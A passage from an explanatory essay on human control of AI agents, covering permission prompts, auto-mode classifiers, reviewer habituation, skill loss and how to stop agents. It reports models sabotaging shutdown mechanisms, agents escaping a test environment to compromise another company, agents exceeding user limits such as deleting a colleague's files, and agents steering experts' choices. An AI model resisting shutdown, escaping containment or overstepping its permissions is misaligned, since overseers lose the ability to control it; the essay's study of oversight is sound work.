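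Cao's framework describes creative control better than a count of prompts does, but it would be hard to apply in court. It depends on what the creator would have done if her reasons had been different, and most creators keep poor records of that. The AI may also have given her those reasons. Cao replies that teachers and markets influence artists too, and asks whether the artist can question the influence and reject it. But in the randomised trial where a coin flip decided which option an agent argued for, the experts were free to reject its advice and usually took it. Under Cao's conditions, those choices might well count as the experts' own. Cao intends the framework to help creators examine their own work, not to settle copyright.

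### Accepting the tenth version

Suppose a man types one line to an agent, asking for a bird feeder that squirrels can't steal from and a picture for the box. He answers the first nine versions with "try again" and accepts the tenth. This feeder has a design nobody has thought of before, in which the perch rests on a spring and anything heavier than a bird pulls a hatch shut over the seed.

He is not the author of the picture under US law, because he did what the art collector did. He probably isn't the inventor of the feeder either, because he had a goal and the agent found the solution. Even if he was the first person to understand how the perch worked, he understood it by looking at a finished design. His nine identical replies don't much resemble the work that impressed the Beijing court, and they gave the agent almost no reasons to respond to.

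Small changes to the story affect the tests differently:

| What he did | US copyright in the picture | US patent on the feeder | Cao's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "try again" nine times | No | Probably not | Not met |
| Described the spring and hatch in his first message | No | Probably yes | Probably met for the feeder |
| Saw the third picture, decided he wanted a comic scene, and steered the rest towards it | Unclear | Probably not | Probably met for the picture |
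| Redrew the squirrel himself | Yes, but only for the squirrel | Probably not | Met for the squirrel |

The two American tests differ most in the second row. If he describes the mechanism well enough for a competent engineer to build it, he can be its inventor without drawing anything. But the Copyright Office will probably say that he has supplied only an idea for the picture, however well he describes it.

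The third row is unclear because the agent may keep the earlier pictures and his objections to them, in which case the tenth version depends on what he said about the third. Allen's prompts apparently did not work this way. The Office's 2025 report still treats a revised prompt much like a new one, but a court might not.

All three tests agree that he can't turn the agent's work into his own just by accepting it.

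### Rights and harms

Copyright and patent laws determine who may profit from a work or stop others from copying it. Leaving a picture without a legal author can do little harm, since anyone may then use it. Lawmakers can also give these rights to someone who had little control over the work. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that a 1988 British law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, even if the work had no human author.

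Responsibility for harm can't depend on the tests for authorship and inventorship. If the hatch traps a bird, the man can't excuse himself by saying that he neither drew nor invented the feeder, because he chose to sell it. Cao describes a wider version of this problem, in which people take the full blame for what they make with AI but must share the credit.

His power to reject versions also matters more for safety than for ownership. Choosing the tenth picture doesn't make him an artist, but rejecting a feeder with a dangerous hatch would protect the birds as well as designing a safe one. He would have to know enough to test the hatch, but "try again" suggests he was judging by looks.

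Dividing a work into parts does carry over to agents. The Office asked which elements of the picture came from Kashtanova's drawing, not whether she controlled the whole picture. Someone who uses an agent could also ask which parts of the result she determined, but she would have to weigh each part by what could go wrong with it. Choosing the stiffness of a spring might not earn anyone a copyright or a patent, but it could determine whether the hatch shuts on a robin.

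The biggest difference between the control needed for authorship and the control needed over an agent is predictability. The Office says authorship depends on the degree of human control, not on whether the outcome was predictable. A photographer who chooses a camera's angle and exposure and leaves it in a forest can own a picture of whatever walks past. But a person who leaves an agent running with access to her customers' records needs a fairly good idea of what it might do with them.

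## Approving actions one at a time

A person who approves every action before it happens doesn't need to predict what an agent will do, because she can refuse any request she dislikes. Coding agents offer this kind of control through permission prompts, which were the normal way to use Claude Code until August 2026. People approve nearly all of these requests, and when researchers inserted a dangerous one among the routine ones, most people approved that too.

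### What a permission prompt shows

Anthropic's documentation gives an example from Claude Code's manual mode, in which the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The agent wants to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, "npm test". The user can then choose among four answers:

- yes;
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way;
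- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of her;
- no.

She can attach a comment to a yes or no. If she refuses and gives a reason, the model receives it and continues working. If she refuses without giving a reason, the agent normally stops.

Standing rules determine which actions need the user's approval. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule requires approval, and an allow rule lets the action run without it. Claude Code checks them in that order, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. The harness enforces all three, whereas an instruction typed to the model only influences what the model attempts. Most commands that only read files run without asking for approval.

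For a command like "npm test", the second answer on the list saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in the same project. A tired user can therefore approve a command for months with one click.

### The case for asking every time

The agent shows the user each action it proposes and goes ahead only if she agrees. The argument is that nothing important then happens without her consent. Unlike a rule written in advance, her decision can draw on everything she knows at that moment, including things she never thought to mention when she set the task.

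All this assumes that a person who sees a request also judges it. Judging a request requires reading it, understanding what it would do, and comparing that with what she wants, but she can click "yes" without doing any of these.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of this assumption. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a project described to them only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran the auto mode classifier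 on the same commands.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
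| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943. Adding the person therefore raises the share of commands stopped from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

The table suggests that the testers were worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed, apparently because some commands were hard for both. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed, instead of 6.

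Nobody in the study worked alongside the classifier, so a real pairing of person and classifier might do better or worse than 943. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might read them more closely, but she might also assume that anything the classifier had passed was safe.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Still, one would expect anyone to do worse after answering 50 harmless prompts in a row.

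#### How far to trust the result

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, chose the dangerous commands itself, and published the study to explain a change that lets its agents work longer without stopping. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. An engineer asked to approve deleting her own company's database has far more reason to stop.

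On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were obviously dangerous. So 13.6% is probably a poor estimate for a careful engineer working on a live system. Still, she would have to do several times better than the testers to match the classifier.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is a better safeguard than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through, and he prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

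### What approval rates show

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex. But careful reviewers could have the same approval rate. If 3 in every 100 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would refuse those three and approve 97%. Someone who refused three at random would also approve 97%, but would approve nearly all the harmful ones. Harmful requests are probably rarer than that, so a perfect reviewer would approve even more. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, researchers need a test in which they know which requests are dangerous.

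Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything they are shown. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a request to run the tests does, because it is in ordinary language and covers many choices, some of which affect what they will get. But a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user spotted a danger. In Claude Code the button is labelled "No, keep planning", and Anthropic's documentation describes it as the way to tell Claude what to change, so many of these rejections may be small revisions. A fair comparison with the 13.6% would require hiding a dangerous step in a plan and measuring how many people find it, which nobody has reported doing.

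Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% had either selected "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips nearly all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Hardly anyone was reviewing actions in these sessions, so using a classifier there didn't mean giving up careful human review.

### Would better prompts help?

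Approval sometimes fails because the prompt is unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains.

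An action that would be harmless alone can also be harmful because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants her auditor to receive only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

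Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
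| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information clearly helped, but the benefit of spelling out the consequence is less certain because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe and people knew their only job was to judge them. They also took twice as long as with the short description. At that speed, a programmer who answered a hundred prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them.

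People can do much better than Anthropic's testers when the requests are few and plain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. One group of 34 approved or refused each of the assistant's 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the group blocked 59.6% of those.

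Their answers look like real judgments. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Each prompt described the action in everyday words, including the money, data or recipient involved, so people could form an opinion without knowing anything about software.

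Yan's result shows that the 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention. But that result came from 18 decisions made in a few minutes, and more than a third of the requests deserved a second look. A coding agent may make dozens of requests before one deserves a second look.

Yan's participants also rated how much control they felt they had. They and two other groups, which used different arrangements, all felt highly in control, even though one of those arrangements let considerably more unrequested actions through. So a user's feeling that approval prompts keep her in control is weak evidence that they do.

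### Growing used to saying yes

Habituation means responding less to something because it keeps happening. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that stopping to check each request "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

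These are self-reports, so they probably overstate how careful people are. Three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which would be a reasonable way to focus their attention. But this only works if people notice that a request is risky, and most of Anthropic's testers apparently didn't.

Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A user may choose "don't ask again" because she trusts the command or because she is tired of being asked, and the software saves the same rule either way.

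There is also evidence from people who review an agent's finished work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. (A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back.) The 11,429 reviews covered about seven months. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half:

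- Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%.
- Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.
- The typical wait before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours.

Comments on particular lines of code also fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. The proposed changes didn't get smaller, so easier work isn't an obvious explanation. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the idea that everyone was responding to better agents.

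The study did not measure how good the code was, which weakens its conclusion. It treats the fall in comments as a sign of less effort, but a reviewer who finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments and approve more often. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which faults agents tend to make, and so needed less discussion to find them. Even in the late half, fewer than four reviews in ten ended in approval, so reviewers were far from approving everything. The study makes habituation plausible but does not establish it, and it is less persuasive than the experiment with the dangerous command, where approving was certainly a mistake.

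### Handing the decision to a classifier

The auto mode classifier is itself a language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. It checks whether an action breaks a rule, whether an exception applies, and whether the user authorised it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

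In that earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Anthropic concluded that someone who already reviews every action carefully might be worse off with the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic reported.

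Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only sessions from users who had agreed to such analysis. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

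These percentages depend heavily on which sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, with six serious accidents in each group, and the system flags all twelve. If it also flags 94 harmless manual sessions and 244 harmless automatic ones, serious accidents make up 6% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones, although the two arrangements are equally dangerous. People may also choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make it look worse than it is. The controlled study doesn't have this problem, because the tester and the classifier were given the same commands.

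### Does a classifier preserve control, or only safety?

A classifier could keep a user safe without leaving her in control, much as automatic brakes can keep a car from hitting anything without taking the driver where she wants to go. Anthropic's study can't show whether users are safe but not in control, because it used commands that almost anyone would want to stop, and meaningful control also depends on the user's own reasons, which may be unusual.

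#### The case that control survives

Tracking doesn't require a person to approve each action, and the classifier's decisions depend on what the user has asked for. It may block a deletion in one session and allow the same deletion in another where she requested it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes how people can specify which systems it should treat as trusted and change what it blocks and allows. The user can still require a prompt for particular actions or return to manual mode.

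Suppose a user cares about a database but would have approved its deletion at the end of the day without reading the request. A classifier that blocks the deletion matches her reasons better than her own click would have. It also leaves her more attention for the plan, where her decisions can change much more. Similarly, a shop owner who hires a night guard still controls who comes in, as long as the guard follows her instructions and she can change them.

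#### The case that only safety survives

An automatic checker can't enforce limits that the user never stated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on tasks that deliberately left some limits unstated. In one task, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files too, and the checker approves.

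Across the three products, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the proper limits and blocked 10% to 37% of the legitimate ones. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help, mainly because 132 of the 143 improper actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

The checkers had no way of knowing these limits, but a real user might well have known that the files belonged to a colleague. The best reason to keep asking people for approval is that a prompt lets them use knowledge they never wrote down. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this, because anyone could see that its commands were dangerous without private knowledge. The user would still have to read the prompt, and it would have to show whose files they were.

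The clinic manager's cancellation page raises the same difficulty. Leaving a cancelled appointment closed destroys nothing and sends no data to the wrong place, so a classifier looking for dangerous actions would have had no basis for flagging it. Approving the agent's commands one by one might not have helped the manager either, since she would have seen code rather than a waiting list.

Responsibility is also less clear. A user who has never looked at the classifier's rules may not understand what it lets through, and the company that wrote the defaults knows nothing about her project. Each may assume that the other has thought about the risk, as the programmers and commanders did with the weapon that nobody properly understood. With prompts, at least somebody has agreed to each action. But it would be odd to say that the 910 Anthropic testers who agreed to a dangerous command were in control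 of what it would have done, and their consent would mainly have helped people to assign blame.

#### What the user has told it

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the missing limits to each request, in a sentence or two. The checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the limits stated, they proposed no improper actions in 384 runs. The limits were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but limits written by real users rarely will be.

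So the classifier preserves a good deal of the user's control over matters she has explicitly addressed, but offers little more than general safety on the rest. A user who was approving everything anyway loses almost no control when the classifier replaces the prompts, but one who was reading them may lose quite a lot, and she may get worse at reviewing if she rarely does it.

Human review can work. In July 2026, a human reviewer refused an unsanctioned change that an AI agent had proposed to a public software project, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

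A user can combine the two arrangements, because an ask rule produces a prompt even in auto mode. The clinic manager could let the classifier handle the test commands and require her own approval for any message to patients. If that meant two prompts a day, each showing the message and its recipients, she would probably read them.

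## Watching an agent and stopping it

Instead of answering approval prompts all day, a person can let an agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defends this arrangement, arguing that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Anthropic also advises against rules that require people to approve every action, because it thinks they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

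This standard is sensible, but it asks a lot of the person. Suppose the clinic manager has an agent move 10,000 future bookings from the clinic's old calendar to a new one. To intervene when it matters, she has to:

- notice that something is going wrong;
- understand it well enough to judge whether to step in;
- act before the harm is done;
- have the authority and the means to stop the agent;
- leave the clinic's records in a safe state when she does.

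People can fail to intervene even when it is easy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. An agent's supervisor has a harder job than those riders, because a bad change to a database looks much like a good one.

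### How people supervised Claude Code

Anthropic's figures cover late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of most actions by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

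Anthropic sees this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. This is plausible, because someone who has turned off approvals can correct the agent during a run only if she is following the work. The higher interruption rate therefore suggests that many experienced users were still paying attention.

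But the increase doesn't show that people stepped in at the right moments. A user who is asked to approve each action can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may only have replaced refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

Many interruptions had little to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied a correction or missing technical context in 32%. In another 31%, they interrupted because Claude was slow or doing too much, or because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they corrected or informed Claude in about 3 turns out of every 100. Researchers can't judge whether that was too few without knowing how many turns needed a correction or more context, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic from reading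 the sessions to find out.

A fall in interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

#### When the agent asks

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. With these pauses, the user doesn't have to notice every problem herself, but they help only with problems the model detects. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

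A question gives the user control only if the agent waits for an answer. In *Claude Code*, Alders (2026) describes a version of the tool, released on 1 July 2026, that gave users about 60 seconds to respond before the agent could continue without them. By Baum and Laux's test, the timer moved the user from in the loop to on the loop. A user who stepped away might have returned to find that the agent had already made the choice. Anthropic later fixed this problem.

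#### Simple and complex tasks

Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are upper limits, because a model classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People seem to have been less involved in complex tasks, which are harder to follow, partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

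Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example), but agents take many actions. If irreversible actions were spread randomly, a job with 100 tool calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, where a supervisor would need to watch much more closely than a 0.8% rate would require.

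A Chinese news report on the move to auto mode, 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, has newer figures. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rules allowing shell commands to run without approval. Of these users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a command can. People therefore kept giving up approvals after the February study, but these figures don't measure whether they also interrupted the agent more often.

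### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises and the less she knows about what is going on. This leaves her least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where she is needed.

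Suppose the clinic's technician used to make every database change herself, but then hands this work to an agent. The work goes well for a year, but with little practice she gets slower at writing database commands. She also loses **situation awareness**, her grasp of what is happening in the system, and no longer knows which records the website depends on. Then the migration goes wrong, and she has a few minutes to diagnose a database she has hardly touched for months.

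The technician's roles as user and overseer also conflict. She wants the migration finished, but she is supposed to look for reasons to stop it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make later models harder to oversee. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, quick approvals from tired reviewers could reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, in which reviewers would find even less to question.

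#### Evidence from agents and from older machines

Mitchell and colleagues review existing research and report no experiment of their own. Their evidence from agents themselves is mainly about shortcuts and inattention. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The randomised trial in which a coin flip decided the agent's advice supports the same conclusion. Herdagdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the experts' final recommendations on whether to roll out or discontinue a policy from the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the analysis alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Yet the experts remembered most of their decisions accurately. They seem to have followed the work reasonably closely without noticing, or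 at least acknowledging, how much the agent had steered it.

The claim that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of skill is mostly inferred from other kinds of automation. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, decades before language models existed. A more recent study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. The inference is reasonable, since agents take away practice much as older automation did, but it gives little idea of how large the effect is. A better test would measure how well people catch an agent's mistakes before and after a year of using one, and compare them with people who did the same work unaided.

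#### Will people adapt?

Some people expect users to adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan of many steps while it runs. This is a good reason to expect that people will find it harder to adapt to agents, but it doesn't show that they won't manage it.

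Other critics think better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. But explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and they don't help someone exhausted after hours of reviewing.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the view that well-aligned models won't need overseers depends on advances that developers haven't yet demonstrated. They also doubt that training on people's preferences will produce such models, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less careful.

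#### Keeping overseers capable

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, including:

- **Deliberate friction.** The overseer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answers a question at a risky moment, such as what evidence would change her mind.
- **Rotation.** People take turns at supervising, with enforced breaks.
- **Practice without the agent.** Overseers regularly do the underlying work themselves.
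- **Planted errors.** The organisation hides known mistakes in the agent's output, and anyone who misses them gets a break or more training.

Planting errors directly tests whether a reviewer is paying attention. Anthropic used this method when it showed 1,053 testers a dangerous command. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers might learn to catch only the kinds of mistake their employer plants.

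Recording a view first may help less than hoped, since experts in the randomised trial often abandoned a side they had already taken. Rotation should reduce fatigue, but each new person has to work out what the agent has been doing. Practising without the agent addresses lost skill most directly, though it uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The clinic's technician, for example, might make one database change in ten by hand. Mitchell and colleagues collected most of these ideas from research on other kinds of automation, and they haven't tested the combination on people who supervise agents.

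### What an order to stop must specify

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor needs a way to stop the agent. Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop is an institutional practice as well as a button. Somebody has to decide what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. These questions are simple for an escalator, where anyone who sees a trapped rider can press the button, but much harder for an agent.

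"Stop the agent" is already ambiguous, because an agent's work is spread over several places. Perez sets out what a stop in each place would leave running:

| Where someone stops the agent | What may continue |
|---|---|
| The model | Instructions it has already issued |
| The agent's access to one tool | The program may try again or use another tool |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Someone or something may start the program elsewhere |
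| The servers that run the model | The program, with tool calls already under way |
| The processors or the power supply | Effects in other systems; a power cut may also damage the logs |

Different organisations often control the places where an agent can be stopped. The clinic can withdraw the agent's access to its calendars, but only the company that provides the model can switch it off.

In July 2026 several hundred OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend only its own systems, while OpenAI, which had power over the agents, apparently didn't know it needed to intervene.

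#### Who may stop it?

The person who notices a problem may have no authority to act. At the clinic, a receptionist would probably discover the double bookings before the manager. California faced a similar problem after a refinery fire in 2012, and its rules now require refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. The clinic could go further and let any receptionist pause the migration, but let only the manager restart it.

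The agent's software also has to check who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

Some models have also resisted being stopped. In experiments with 13 models, several sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. These tests were contrived, and in a set of more realistic situations the rate of resistance was about 16%. Perez concludes that a stop shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. The harness that carries out the model's requests is conventional software, so if the manager cancels the harness's password for the calendar, the model can't change another booking through that account, whatever text it produces.

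#### Orders from courts and regulators

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a good example of a complete stop order. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration banned flights of the aircraft with immediate effect, but allowed those already in the air to complete their "soonest planned landing". The ban ended in 2020, when the regulator specified the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

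An order to stop an agent should name the agents and tasks it covers, specify what happens to work in progress, require people to preserve the logs, and set the conditions for restarting. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define that term.

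Perez also examined a public database of harms involving AI and found that nobody and nothing had stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. This is weak evidence of how often people fail to stop agents, because few of the incidents involved agents, the database contains only reported cases, and the two language models that classified the incidents disagreed about the stop in a fifth of them. In the incidents that did involve agentic systems, which for Perez include self-driving cars, the main thing missing was the technical means to stop them. If that holds more widely, giving officials the legal power to order a stop won't be enough.

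### Stopping halfway

Stopping a saw or a mill usually removes the danger, but stopping an agent may not, because other people and programs may keep using the records it left behind.

Suppose the clinic's agent copies each booking to the new calendar and then deletes it from the old one. The manager sees an error and stops the agent after 6,000 bookings. The old calendar now shows those 6,000 appointments as free. If the website still uses the old calendar, other patients will book them, and double bookings will keep increasing after the agent has stopped, so letting it finish might have been safer.

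Money transfers can go wrong in the same way. An agent might withdraw £5,000 from one account and then pay it into another. If someone stops the agent between the two steps, the money has left the first account but not reached the second. Banks have procedures for interrupted transfers within their own systems, but an agent that combines separate tools may have none.

Some physical systems have this problem too. A chemical plant's equipment controls heat and pressure, so an abrupt halt can cause the release the operators wanted to prevent. They have to shut the plant down in a set order.

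Stopping a system can also remove a safeguard. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town, where it derailed and burned, killing 47 people.

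#### Repairing the damage

The clinic could restore last night's copy of the old calendar to bring back the 6,000 bookings, but this would erase any that patients had made since. Engineers therefore often add compensating actions, which counteract a step instead of erasing it, as a refund does for a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback that returns an agent to a saved point and, where possible, compensates for each later step that has already taken effect. Some steps can't be compensated for. If the clinic sends a patient's details to the wrong person, for example, it can apologise but can't undo the disclosure.

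Restarting the job has its own risks, because an interrupted agent may be unable to determine whether its last action went through. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), retrying an action is safe only if there is evidence that it never happened, doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once (as with deleting a booking), or the receiving system discards duplicates. Otherwise, the agent could, for example, pay a supplier twice.

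An agent's work can also take effect after the user has interrupted it. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, point out that an old run may still have unsent output and unfinished tasks when a new run replaces it. Their system, built at NVIDIA, allows only the current version of a run to publish output. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no outdated output got through. This solves the problem of late output, but not of changes the agent made before the interruption.

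#### Planning for a stop

The manager could avoid most of this by having the agent do the job in a different order. The agent would copy all 10,000 bookings without changing the old calendar. The technician would check the copies, switch the website to the new calendar in a single step, and delete the old bookings a week later. If somebody stopped the agent before the switch, patients could keep using the old calendar.

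It would also help to give the agent two stop controls, one that lets it finish the current batch of bookings and one that halts it immediately. Perez notes that machinery standards make a similar distinction between winding a machine down under control and cutting its power at once. The manager should let the batch finish if the migration is merely slow or confused. But if the agent has started texting patients the wrong appointment times, she should halt it at once and sort out the half-moved calendar afterwards.

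## Setting the rules before the agent starts

The clinic manager could have avoided most of the trouble with her calendar migration by setting the order of the work before the agent began. Baum and colleagues base their general account of control on decisions like this. They argue that a principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts, should write a **normative agenda**, which is a set of rules, limits, values and escalation conditions for the agent to work under. The principal should then inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda for the next run.

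One proposal is to keep approvals and stop controls mainly for situations specified in advance in an agenda, because approving every action defeats the purpose of delegating and periodic review comes too late.

### The five jobs of a supervisor

The account draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machines, including remotely operated undersea vehicles. He divided the supervisor's work into five functions. For the research leader whose agent handles her correspondence, they might look like this:

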